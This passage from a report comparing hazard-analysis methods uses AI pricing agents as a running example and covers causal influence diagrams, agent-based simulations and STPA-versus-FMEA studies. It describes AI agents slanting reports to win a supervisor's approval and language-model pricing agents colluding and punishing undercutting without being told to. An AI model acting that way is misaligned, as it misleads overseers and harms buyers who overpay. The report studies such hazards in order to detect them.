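| Price spiral | A chain of prices, with a node for each seller on each day | No |
| Gradual loosening | A manager's decisions about exemptions, month by month | Partly, by showing why each exemption pays |

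The shared error is easy to draw because an influence diagram also models probabilities. A single node for misreading the supplier's notice, with arrows to both prices, shows the dependence between the agents more directly than a repeated event in a fault tree, though both methods give the same result if the probabilities are the same. But nobody gains from the misreading, so a test for incentives would not detect it.

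To analyse late correction, the analyst can treat the supervisor as the decision-maker who aims to prevent harm. The value-of-information test then shows that knowing the current price could help the supervisor, which points to the same immediate alert as the STPA scenario. But the diagram has no time scale, so the analyst must draw separate nodes for separate moments to show how late the freeze comes.

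Gradual loosening of supervision is harder to show. If the firm rewards a manager for sales, a path from "grant an exemption" through sales to the manager's reward explains why exemptions accumulate. The path doesn't show supervision weakening over time unless the analyst adds the supervisor's workload and repeats the diagram for each month. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that changing causal relationships are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

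The price spiral also has to become a chain, with A's price on Monday affecting B's price on Monday, which affects A's price on Tuesday. As in a control structure, the arrows don't show the size of an effect. The analyst could add the two sellers' multipliers to the model and calculate the result, but no incentive test would give them a reason to.

The spiral poses a more basic difficulty, because an analyst who draws both programs as agents must assume that each chooses the best price for its seller. No seller maximises profit by asking $23 million for a textbook about flies, so under that assumption the spiral could not happen.

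### What counts as an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to decide which parts of a system to draw as agents. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat by itself doesn't qualify, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

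The two pricing programs on Amazon in 2011 were like thermostats, because they would have kept the same multipliers even if every buyer had left. An analyst should therefore draw their prices as chance nodes and the sellers' choices of multiplier as decisions. The diagram then allows the price spiral again, because the sellers chose their multipliers without anticipating each other's.

It is less clear whether a modern pricing agent fits the definition. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually isn't an agent once training has stopped, because it won't adapt without retraining. But a language model can sometimes read about a change and respond immediately. One way to apply the definition is to tell the agent that its supervisor's approval no longer affects its reward, and see whether its reports change. If they become less flattering, the agent was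 probably shaping them to win approval.

An incentive test can give opposite results depending on which parts of a system the analyst draws as agents. Kenton and colleagues describe an actor-critic system, a common design in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each possible action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose one. If the analyst draws only the critic as an agent, the test for control incentives wrongly finds no incentive to influence the outside world. If the analyst draws both as agents, the test no longer applies, because it only covers diagrams with a single agent. If the analyst draws the whole system as one agent, the test finds the incentive. The same problem would arise for a pricing agent in which one program forecasts profits and another picks the price with the highest forecast.

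An analyst can also choose the right agents but misread an arrow. To remove a recommender's incentive to manipulate opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts rather than for real clicks. They warned that the predictions must be based on the user's original opinions, not on opinions that earlier recommendations had changed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the published diagram is compatible with either kind of prediction. If the model was trained on ordinary data from past users, it may have learned how recommendations change people, and the recommender could still be adapting to its influence on them.

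A firm could make the same mistake by rewarding its pricing agent for the approval that a model of the supervisor predicts. If the model learned from days when slanted reports had won approval, the agent would still gain by writing them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if the rules governing everything except the agents' decisions don't depend on one another. The ordinary diagram doesn't show whether this condition holds, so they recommend drawing those rules as additional nodes.

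Even a node's type depends on what else the analyst includes. If the diagram omits the agent's reward, Kenton and colleagues' method may classify the supervisor's approval as the agent's goal, when it is only a means to the reward. Their advice on choosing variables includes using only those that someone could clearly measure and change, but their method can't supply a variable that nobody has thought of.

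### Harm that nobody wants

The control test doesn't cover side effects. Suppose the analyst adds a node for the amount by which buyers overpay, with an arrow to it from the agent's price but no arrow from it to the agent's reward. The agent then has no incentive to control that amount, although its decisions cause it. It doesn't gain by harming buyers as such, but its prices can still harm them. To find such harms, the analyst has to follow the arrows from each decision to each loss separately, and the published tests don't include this step.

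The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because analysts can draw conclusions before they know any numbers. But a large diagram may contain dozens of possible incentives, and a firm would need to know which ones deserve attention.

An agent may also fail to act on an incentive it has. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis by Everitt and colleagues descriptive, and argues that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. In the market, this might happen if the firm calculated a reward for its pricing agent but never trained the agent on it or told the agent about it.

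*GT-HarmBench* (2026) bears more directly on whether language models optimise. It tests them on games with two players and two choices each, the same form as one round of the pricing game, and scores equilibrium play separately from play that is best for the group. When the researchers added prompts describing arrangements that should encourage cooperation, the score for play that is best for the group rose by 0.04 to 0.31, depending on the model, while the score for equilibrium play changed by only −0.01 to 0.04. An analyst who knows the payoffs therefore can't assume what a particular model will choose, and would do well to test the two pricing agents on such games.

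Another option is to model the agents' mistaken beliefs. *A Language for Modeling Agents' Decision Making Processes in Games* introduces networks of influence diagrams, in which each agent can have its own, possibly false, model of the world and of the other agents. An analyst could use one to model two sellers who misunderstand each other's pricing rules, but would have to know what each seller wrongly believes.

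### Do analysts find more with these diagrams?

Researchers continue to find uses for the notation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, which is close to the supervisor's problem with the report. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses multi-agent diagrams to design interventions that guide several learning agents towards a desired outcome. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draw a causal influence diagram of their own situation before they act, then revise it as they learn more. Outsiders can check that diagram, although an agent could overlook a variable as easily as a human analyst could.

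None of this work measures which hazards analysts notice with the diagrams and miss without them. No published study appears to compare causal influence diagrams with fault trees, bow-ties, STPA or any other hazard notation in this way. The case for their advantage on incentives therefore rests on what the notation can express and on worked examples, mostly by the researchers who developed it. Everitt, commenting on Zac Kenton's Alignment Forum post about *Discovering Agents*, wrote that he saw the main value of such work as "conceptual clarification". That view may partly explain why nobody seems to have run such a comparison.

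The nearest comparisons concern tasks other than hazard analysis. *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering* compares an influence diagram with a rule-based expert system for diagnosing and treating root disorders in apple trees, covering the effort each approach required and how each dealt with uncertainty. Bielza and Shenoy (1997), in *A Comparison of Decision Trees, Influence Diagrams and Valuation Networks*, used three notations to solve the same decision problem about a reactor. Their problem was already specified, whereas a hazard analyst has to work out which variables to include.

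## What does an agent-based model show and hide?

A causal influence diagram can show that two sellers have a reason to keep their prices high, but not how often they will do so. An analyst can use an agent-based model to simulate the market thousands of times and count the runs in which they do.

### Finding a hazard by running a model

In an agent-based model, the agents are whatever acts. In the market, these are the two pricing programs, their supervisors and perhaps the buyers. Each agent has rules that turn what it observes into an action. The agents share an environment, which includes the displayed prices and the suppliers' notices, and a schedule determines when each agent acts. Rules often involve chance, for example to decide when a buyer arrives, so the modeller runs the model many times with different random numbers.

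To search for hazards, the analyst writes a test for a harmful state, such as a price more than double the previous month's average, and has the program flag every run that reaches that state. The share of runs flagged is an estimate of the hazard's probability. The analyst then reads back through the flagged runs to see what led to it.

An agent-based simulation can produce a sequence of events that nobody had thought of, whereas someone drawing a fault tree has to think of a cause before adding it. But the analyst still has to define the harmful state before running the simulation, much as they would choose the top event of a fault tree.

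### The price spiral, round by round

The two Amazon sellers of 2011 make a model small enough to run by hand. In each round, profnath applies its multiplier of 0.9983 and bordeebook then applies its own of 1.270589. If bordeebook starts at $50, the run looks like this:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $49.92 | $63.42 |
| 2 | $63.31 | $80.45 |
| 3 | $80.31 | $102.04 |
| 10 | $424 | $539 |
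| 20 | $4,574 | $5,812 |
| 30 | $49,312 | $62,655 |
| 42 | $855,000 | $1,087,000 |

The product of the multipliers is about 1.2684, so a starting price p becomes p × 1.2684ⁿ after n rounds. The price doubles in about 2.9 rounds (ln 2 / ln 1.2684) and grows 20,000-fold, from $50 to $1 million, in 41.7 rounds. At one round a day, it reaches $1 million in about six weeks.

The formula also fits the recorded prices. When Eisen's laboratory found the book, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million* quotes Eisen's observation that bordeebook was asking 1.270589 times as much, or about $2.198 million. Ten more rounds raise bordeebook's price to $23.70 million, the peak price.

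Prices rise if the product of the two multipliers is above one, fall if it is below one, and stay constant if it is exactly one. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, prices spiral upward if bordeebook's markup is more than about 0.17%. The update schedule affects only the speed. If both sellers updated simultaneously, each using the other's previous price, the same 27% rise would take two rounds instead of one.

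### When algebra is not enough

Suppose a third seller joins and prices at 0.99 times its cheapest rival, and the other two now also base their prices on their cheapest rival. Profnath and the newcomer undercut each other, so the lowest price falls by about 1.2% a round, and bordeebook's price falls with it instead of spiralling upward.

Prices start climbing again after an ordinary sale, when either of the two cheap sellers sells its only copy and leaves. Bordeebook and the remaining seller then base their prices only on each other's, and prices rise by about 26% or 27% a round, depending on which seller is left.

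An analyst could still work this out on paper. With a dozen sellers who restock, reprice at random times and refuse to sell below cost, there would be too many cases, and the practical way to find out what happens would be to run the model. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, describe a distinction by the philosopher Mark Bedau. A system's behaviour is "resultant" if someone can derive it from the parts without simulation, and "weakly emergent" if they can derive it only by simulation. The two-seller spiral is resultant, so an analyst who thinks to multiply the two numbers doesn't need an agent-based model.

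### Sellers that learn

Fixed multipliers are enough to produce a price spiral, but sustained high prices depend on how each agent responds to its rival and to its own profits.

In 2020, Calvano and three other economists simulated markets in which Q-learning programs set the prices. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action in each situation, updates them from the profits it earns, and usually picks the action with the highest score. The programs did not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish undercutting with several periods of low prices before returning to high ones, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

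Researchers still disagree about what those runs mean. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites studies in which apparently collusive prices arose because the programs had explored too few alternatives. Buyers overpay whether the cause is collusion or too little exploration, but a supervisor would need to know which it was to choose a remedy.

Q-learning programs also need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them easily, so some economists doubted that the problem would arise outside the laboratory. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested agents without these drawbacks. Two language-model agents set prices over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales, but never the formula for demand. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion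 or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was a program. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level, and a later check with a much newer model, GPT-5.2, gave similar results.

Fish and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist would have earned. A supervisor comparing the two texts would probably not have guessed that the difference mattered.

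To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from a chosen point and replaced the agent's latest written reasoning with text from another session that advised against a price war. Prices were then substantially higher. They conclude that worry about price wars is one cause of the high prices. The agents also tended to respond to a low price with low prices for several rounds, which is the kind of retaliation that makes undercutting unprofitable in the repeated pricing game.

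### Four firms and four language models

Lee's experiment had four firms instead of two, and the firms could run on different models. Each agent used the cheapest model from one of four providers (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model), with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee tested 11 combinations of models and ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds per run.

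Every unit costs 1 to supply, and firm i's share of the buyers is

e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (1 + the sum of e^(4(2 − pⱼ)) over all four firms),

where p is a price and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. At the competitive price of about 1.33, each firm earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge the monopoly price of about 2.05, each earns 0.20. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each of them with 0.08, so the temptation to undercut is strong.

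When all four firms ran on Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. It was zero for GPT, because the agents' prices drifted above the monopoly level, never settled, and drove away too many buyers.

The GPT result shows that the test for a harmful state can determine whether an analyst flags a run. Under the demand formula, four firms that all charge about 2.71 earn the same profit, 0.08, as four firms that all charge 1.33. An analyst who flagged runs by profit would classify both markets as competitive, though buyers in the first pay about twice as much. Lee therefore measures prices as well.

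Using different models did not reliably protect buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that differences between agents generally weakened collusion, but in Lee's experiment the mixed markets as a group did not differ significantly from the uniform ones. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini started with the highest prices and pulled the others' prices up, while Claude started lower and followed its rivals' prices down. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

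In the mixed markets, Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. A supervisor at a firm with a DeepSeek agent would see it undercutting its rival, which looks like healthy competition, and would have to look at the whole market to see that the price was high.

Other simulations have produced high prices through market division. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes language-model agents that could sell several products and divided the market between them without being told to. An analyst who searched for two sellers charging the same high price for the same book would miss this, because only one seller would offer that book.

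The evidence conflicts on whether telling agents not to collude works. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which this instruction made no difference, while an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion. In the *Fragility* experiments, a similar instruction brought prices down almost to cost. The agents chose quantities in the first study and prices in the second, which may or may not explain the difference. A firm would have to test its own agents with its own instructions.

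### The runway alert that hardly helped

In *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013) used two methods to assess a scenario in which an aircraft taxis onto a runway while another may be taking off. The first assessment used an event tree, which starts from an initial event and branches according to whether each safeguard works. The second used simulations of an agent-based model of the people and technical systems involved.

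The two methods differed substantially on what kept the aircraft apart. In *Runway Collision Risk*, Stroeve (2016) looks back on the comparison and says the event-based estimate of collision risk was "considerably lower" than the simulated one. He puts the simulated risk for a scenario of this kind, in which lost pilots cross an active runway in good visibility, at about one collision per 5,000 take-offs. A system that alerts the air traffic controller barely changed that figure.

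In earlier assessments with fault trees and event trees, analysts had concluded that the alert significantly reduced risk. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa attribute the discrepancy to timing. In most runs where the alert let the controller warn a pilot, one of the pilots had already seen the other aircraft and begun to respond. When neither pilot had noticed, the warning often came too late to help.

For example, suppose pilots alone fail to resolve one conflict in 100, and the alert would prevent nine in ten collisions if it worked equally well in every conflict. Multiplying gives one collision per 1,000 conflicts. But the conflicts pilots fail to resolve are mostly those with the least time left. If the alert prevents a collision in only one in ten of these unresolved conflicts, there are nine collisions per 1,000 conflicts.

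Bouarfa, Blom and colleagues (2013), in *Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation*, measured how much each safeguard contributed by switching off the alerts and the monitoring by each person in every combination. They ran each of the 16 combinations a million times:

| What is switched off | Collision risk compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 (about 1.7 collisions per 10,000 runs) |
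| Alerts | 1.1 times |
| Monitoring by the pilot taking off | 1.9 times |
| Alerts and monitoring by the pilot taking off | About 12.5 times |
| Monitoring by the taxiing pilot | About 60 times |
| All monitoring and alerts | 556 times |

If the alerts and the departing pilot's monitoring reduced risk independently, losing both would multiply the risk by about 1.1 × 1.9, or 2.1. The simulated figure is six times as high, because each compensates for the loss of the other. So no single number describes how effective the alerts are, which is a problem for anyone rating them as one barrier in a bow-tie diagram.

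The value of the alerts also depended on visibility. In reduced visibility, Stroeve reports, the risk without alerts rose to about one collision per 200 take-offs. Alerting the controller cut that risk by a factor of 3.8, and adding alerts in both cockpits cut it by a factor of 31. Even in good visibility, the cockpit alerts reduced the risk by a factor of 2.8, because the pilots did not have to wait for the controller to relay the warning.

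This does not prove that the simulated risks are correct. Both estimates come from models, and the researchers who ran the comparison had also developed the simulation method. An STPA team asking whether an alert could come too late might well have described the same mechanism, but it could not have worked out from a control structure that the delay made the alert almost worthless on a clear day.

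### How many known hazards can a model represent?

The runway study covers one scenario. In a related project, researchers examined how much of air traffic safety an agent-based model could represent. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, has collected more than 4,000 hazards since 1995, mainly from brainstorming sessions with pilots and controllers. Researchers merged duplicates and removed local details, which left 525 hazards.

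Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013), in *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, took a random half of these and asked which ones they could represent with a set of building blocks for agents. One block represents the modes of a technical system, such as working or failed. Another represents what each agent believes about the others, including beliefs that are out of date. They began with the 13 blocks already in use at NLR and added more in two stages:

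| Building blocks | Well covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 already in use | 58% | 11% | 30% |
| 11 more from a university research group | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| 14 more, chosen for the remaining gaps | 92% | 6% | Under 3% |

The final 92% is weak evidence that the blocks would cover other hazards, because the researchers chose the last 14 to fit hazards that the others had missed. Ten of those 14 are each used for a single hazard, such as ice on the wings. Any set of blocks can reach high coverage this way. The other half of the hazards, which the team set aside for later validation, would be a fairer test. For a new kind of system, the 58% that the existing blocks covered is probably a better guide.

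The team also judged coverage by "mental simulation", in which analysts discussed whether a block could reproduce a hazard but did not run the block. The percentages therefore describe what a modeller could write down once somebody has named the hazard.

Fault trees also do well by that standard. In *Studying hazards for resilience modelling in ATM*, Stroeve, Everdij and Blom acknowledge that almost any of the hazards could go into a fault tree or event tree as an event or condition. But they object that an analyst learns little from putting a hazard there, because the tree doesn't represent how the hazard develops or how it affects everyone else.

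The block for agents' beliefs about each other was by far the most useful, and helped to represent 41% of the hazards. Blom, Stroeve and Bosse compare the spread of errors between agents to a game of Chinese whispers. The supervisor who still believes yesterday's report is a small example of this.

### The other test hazards

An agent-based model can represent the five remaining test hazards, but what the runs add depends on how much the modeller had to assume.

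| Test hazard | What the modeller writes | What the runs can add |
|---|---|---|
| Single error | A chance that an agent misplaces a decimal point | How many buyers overpay before someone corrects it |
| Shared error | A chance that both agents misread the same notice | How the joint error affects buyers, but not how likely it is |
| Late correction | How often agents reprice and supervisors check | How quickly a freeze has to come |
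| Influence on the supervisor | A choice of honest or slanted reports, and the supervisor's response | How often slanting pays |
| Gradual loosening | When managers grant exemptions, and how much a supervisor can read | When supervision becomes too weak |

An agent-based model adds the most to the analysis of late correction, because a run can supply the number of minutes that the STPA requirement left open. If the two sellers in the spiral repriced every minute instead of every day, prices would double in about three minutes and a $50 book would pass a million dollars in 42 minutes. A supervisor who had to act before the price doubled would have less than three minutes, which probably rules out a person reading reports and favours an automatic limit.

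Simulated time also helps analysts study how checks loosen gradually. If a manager exempts 2% of the products still subject to checks each week, only 0.98⁵², or about 35%, are still checked after a year. In a more realistic model, the manager might grant exemptions faster when sales are poor or when earlier exemptions have caused no trouble, and the modeller can see how soon the checks stop catching errors. But somebody has to think of such a rule first. NLR's original 13 blocks did not fully cover air traffic hazards such as bending rules to gain an advantage, complacency and a poor safety culture.

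### What a run leaves out

An agent with coded rules cannot do anything its rules don't allow. If the modeller gives the pricing agent no way to slant its report, no run will contain a slanted report. Leaving out a behaviour can also make a model too pessimistic. With only the two multipliers in the Amazon model, the price spiral never stops, but according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the real spiral ended when profnath noticed the price.

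Simulations with real language models relax this limit, because the modeller no longer has to write the decision rule. The GPT agents in Lee's market drifted above the monopoly price, though nobody had programmed them to. Such simulations also let analysts measure the shared error. A marketplace operator could give both sellers' agents the same 1,000 ambiguous notices. If agent A misread 20 of them and agent B misread 12 of the same 20, 60% of A's misreadings would be shared, and an analyst could use that figure in a fault tree instead of a guess.

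The environment still restricts what the agents can do. Lee's agents could return only a price, a short plan and a short note on what they had learned. The plan and the note went only to the agent itself, so the agents could not mislead a supervisor or send a message to a rival. To test whether agents would influence a supervisor, the modeller would have to add one who reads free text and can act on it. The results also apply only to the models and instructions tested, so a firm that updates its base model would have to run the simulation again.

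Finding rare hazards takes many runs. In the runway study, a million runs at normal risk produced about 170 collisions, enough for a reasonable estimate. If an event had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in each run, a million runs would almost certainly produce none, so air traffic researchers use special sampling methods for such events. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, which is enough to establish what usually happens but not what happens occasionally. If a hazard appears in none of the 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

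A million runs with language models would also be expensive. Each of Lee's runs takes 800 calls to a model, so a million runs would take 800 million calls. At the prices and response lengths Lee reports, the output alone would cost about $450,000 with Claude in all four firms, or about $23,000 with GPT-5 nano.

Running a model more times makes its estimate more precise but does not correct a wrong assumption. Blom, Stroeve and Bosse describe a separate analysis of how much the estimated risk could change because of errors in the parameters, missing hazards and differences between the model and reality. Analysts can use it to find which assumptions matter most, but not to confirm them. Collisions are too rare to check the estimate directly, so analysts have to rely on evidence about the parts, such as how quickly pilots react. Market modellers have more data on prices, but a few lines of instructions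 affected how Fish and colleagues' agents behaved, which suggests that results from one firm's set-up may not apply to another's.

A flagged run shows what happened, but the analyst still has to work out why. Bouarfa and colleagues logged when each of ten events first occurred, including alerts, warnings and braking, and compared the runs that ended in a collision with those that did not. The comparison suggested that early detection by the people involved was the main protection. When the agents are language models, an analyst can also read the explanations they generate, but Lee treats these only as description because they may not match what produced the action.

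Changing one thing and running the model again is often more convincing, as Fish and colleagues did with the agents' reasoning. In the three-seller market, the log would show a sale before every spiral, but also many other events. The analyst could restart a flagged run just before the sale, keep the same random numbers, and give the seller a second copy so that it stayed in the market. If prices then kept falling, the seller's departure had set off the spiral.

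## When several methods analyse the same system, which finds more?

Once someone has named a hazard, an analyst can usually represent it in several notations. To learn whether a team would have found it unprompted, researchers have to give the same system to people using different methods and compare what they report. Few researchers have done this, and most published comparisons are between STPA and an older method.

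### Nine reports from 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) came closest to a proper experiment in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using STPA for one, FMEA for another and fault trees for the third. This limited how much one unusually good group could favour a single method.

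The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. They had to list safety requirements for the software, for example that the train doors must stay closed while the train is moving. Each group agreed on a single list per system, so the experiment produced nine reports, three for each method.

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
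| Recall in each report | 0.40, 0.45, 0.47 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.36 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.30 |
| Median coverage of requirement types | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Coverage in each report | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The paper gives the mean, median and standard deviation for each method, which are enough to work out the individual values because each method has only three reports. The coverage figures of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30 that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call means are medians. The means are 0.70, 0.63 and 0.40, so the fault-tree groups did somewhat better than the paper's text suggests.

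STPA had the highest recall for all three systems, and its advantage over both other methods was statistically significant. The methods' results overlapped more on coverage. The best FMEA report covered as many types of requirement as the best STPA report, and the best fault-tree report covered as many as the weakest STPA report.

Recall is normally the share of all existing requirements that a method finds. Nobody knew how many requirements these systems really had, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each group's total by the number that all the groups reported for the same system. The three mean recalls add up to exactly 1.000. If two groups had listed the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the combined total, the sum would be more than one. So either no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates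 separately. If they counted duplicates separately, recall measures only how long each group's list was compared with the others.

The lists may also have been short. For one system the shares are 0.474, 0.316 and 0.211, which would fit lists of nine, six and four requirements, or longer lists in the same proportions. If the STPA group listed nine requirements and the system had 50, the group found 18% of them, not 47%. Splitting each of those nine into two would have raised its recall to 0.64, even though the group had found nothing new.

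Coverage is harder to inflate by splitting, but it depends on how the requirements are sorted into types. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based their types, such as missing feedback or wrong output, partly on a list of control flaws from one of Leveson's books. STPA analysts look for flaws of this kind anyway, so the scoring probably favoured them.

The time limit, by contrast, may have lowered STPA's recall. The STPA groups used an average of 116 of their 120 minutes, so some may have had to stop early. Even so, STPA's mean recall divided by its mean time was about 10% higher than FMEA's and 45% higher than that of fault trees.

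The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write longer lists of software requirements with STPA. It is weaker evidence about hazards in general, partly because the task suited some methods better than others. STPA analysts go through every command a controller can give, which is a natural way to write requirements for a controller. An analyst who draws a fault tree for one unwanted event has no reason to list requirements unrelated to that event.

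### A broader FMEA

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. They studied a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman and other colleagues had published an STPA analysis of this system in 2014. The 2017 team carried out an FMEA of it and concluded that the two sets of results were similar.

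The team combined ordinary FMEA, the classic method for finding broken parts, with a version for software. The causes they considered included software defects, faulty interfaces, signals between hardware and software, security breaches and missed deadlines. In one example, the car brakes when it shouldn't because of a defect in the software that determines brake pressure. An STPA analyst would describe this as a braking command that creates a hazard when given. With prompts this broad, analysts can record many of the same findings in either a table of failures or a control structure.

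Sulaman and colleagues note that FMEA analysts consider only one cause of an effect at a time. Better prompts would not remove this limit. In the price spiral, neither seller's pricing rule would do harm alone, so an analyst who examined the rules in separate rows of the table could find no hazard in either.

The comparison was qualitative, and the two analyses were not independent. Sulaman had already worked on the STPA analysis, so the FMEA team may have known some of what to expect. This would make the results more alike than those of two separate teams.

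The team also ranked the failures by scoring severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplying the three scores. In the paper's description, a cause that existing checks almost always detect scores 5 for detectability, and one they almost never detect scores 1. A severe failure (5) with a low probability (2) would get a risk number of 50 if it was easy to detect and only 10 if it was almost never detected. The scale seems to have been reversed by mistake, either in the paper or in the analysis. The error would not change which failures the team found, but it could change which ones a designer fixed first.

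### The fire at the fertilizer plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. In Leveson's account, a HAZOP team analysed a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal system before the plant opened. The team's leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked its results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about alarms, interlocks (automatic devices that block unsafe operations), control actions and procedures.

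A hydrogen fire broke out after the plant had started up, partly because the design did not cut off the seal gas, which prevents leaks around moving parts, when a reactor called the methanator shut down automatically. The HAZOP team had not identified the need for this cutoff. A separate team then analysed the same system with STPA, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. The team anticipated the causes of the fire and recommended the corrective actions the plant had needed.

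The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. If "time" means hours spent in meetings, the STPA team used less than a quarter of the labour. Its members also knew less about the plant, although they could ask questions that arose from their analysis.

Both teams found physical failures and deviations, such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team did not adequately consider several other kinds of cause:

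- missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controls, and safety functions that the designers had left out
- missing feedback, so that a controller could not make a safe decision
- conflicting commands, such as an automatic shutdown downstream while an operator opens a valve by hand
- operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation, and gaps in their training
- common causes that defeat backups

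This is the best evidence for STPA among the published comparisons, because both teams were expert, the system was real and the STPA team did not know what it was supposed to find. The missing cut-off is also the sort of cause that STPA's questions should reveal, since it is a needed command that nobody gives. A HAZOP team could have found it by asking about gas flow in that pipe while the methanator was shut down, but they would have had to think of that situation first.

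However, HAZOP could hardly have done well in this comparison, because the plant had already had an incident that its HAZOP missed. Any accidents that the 436 actions prevented could not be counted. A fair test would also have HAZOP teams analyse plants where engineers relied on STPA from the beginning and an accident still happened, without telling the teams about the accident.

The STPA team was blinded, but someone chose this system for a second analysis because of its history, and whoever answered the team's questions may have known that history too. Even if the answers came only from old documents, they could have been more detailed on some subjects than on others. Leveson also lists what the HAZOP team missed but not what the STPA team missed, so we can't tell from her account whether any of the 436 actions addressed a cause that STPA overlooked.

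The study also has close ties to STPA. Leveson, who developed the method, garbles the names in her reference to the study, but they appear to include John Thomas, her co-author on the *STPA Handbook*. These ties are no reason to dismiss the result, but they make replication by outsiders more valuable.

### Aircraft brakes and nuclear controls

Leveson, Thomas and others also published a comparison in 2014 of STPA and ARP 4761, the aviation industry's recommended process for safety assessment, which includes fault trees, FMEA and an analysis of common causes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, the team applied both to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found that STPA identified hazards ARP 4761 had left out, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations.

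Here STPA was compared with several older methods together, so each older method could find hazards that the others missed. But the comparison was a case study by STPA's developers, who judged the methods partly on their accident models and their treatment of people and software, the areas where they had set out to improve on the older methods.

Some comparisons by STPA's advocates are only meant to teach. Thomas (2020) compared STPA, HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA on a cooling system for a course, and warned on an early slide that he had selected the STPA results to show key differences between the methods. This makes the example unsuitable for estimating how much each method finds.

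The American nuclear industry had reason to compare methods because power stations were replacing analogue controls with digital ones. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, explained its work at a meeting of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission committee, transcribed in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). Ray Torok, an EPRI project manager, said engineers at its member companies had found the traditional methods less effective for digital equipment than they would like.

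Torok's explanation was partly that FMEA starts with the parts, so a team can spend much of its effort on failures that don't affect safety. An engineer who knows every way a valve can fail still can't predict the effect on a plant without knowing what the valve does there. Torok suggested that a 1,000-page FMEA might shrink to 100 pages if the team first worked down from the outcomes it wanted to prevent, though he was guessing at the numbers. Like Leveson, he said that software can cause problems without being faulty. He added that faulty software can be safe if engineers design the rest of the plant to cope with it.

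Slides from Idaho National Laboratory list the five methods that EPRI compared: FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and PGA (purpose graph analysis). Williams and Clark, in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, describe how EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories, where both authors work, evaluated methods for this purpose. The criteria covered whether a method could:

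- describe the plant as a whole
- rank its risks
- identify new kinds of failure in digital parts
- describe new interactions that digital designs make possible
- show how those failures and interactions affect the system
- display the connections between digital and other equipment

Williams and Clark report that STPA and fault trees each did well, but that no single method in its existing form could deal with all the hazards of digital systems in nuclear plants. This fits the limits of the two notations, since a fault tree cannot represent a feedback loop and a control structure gives no basis for ranking.

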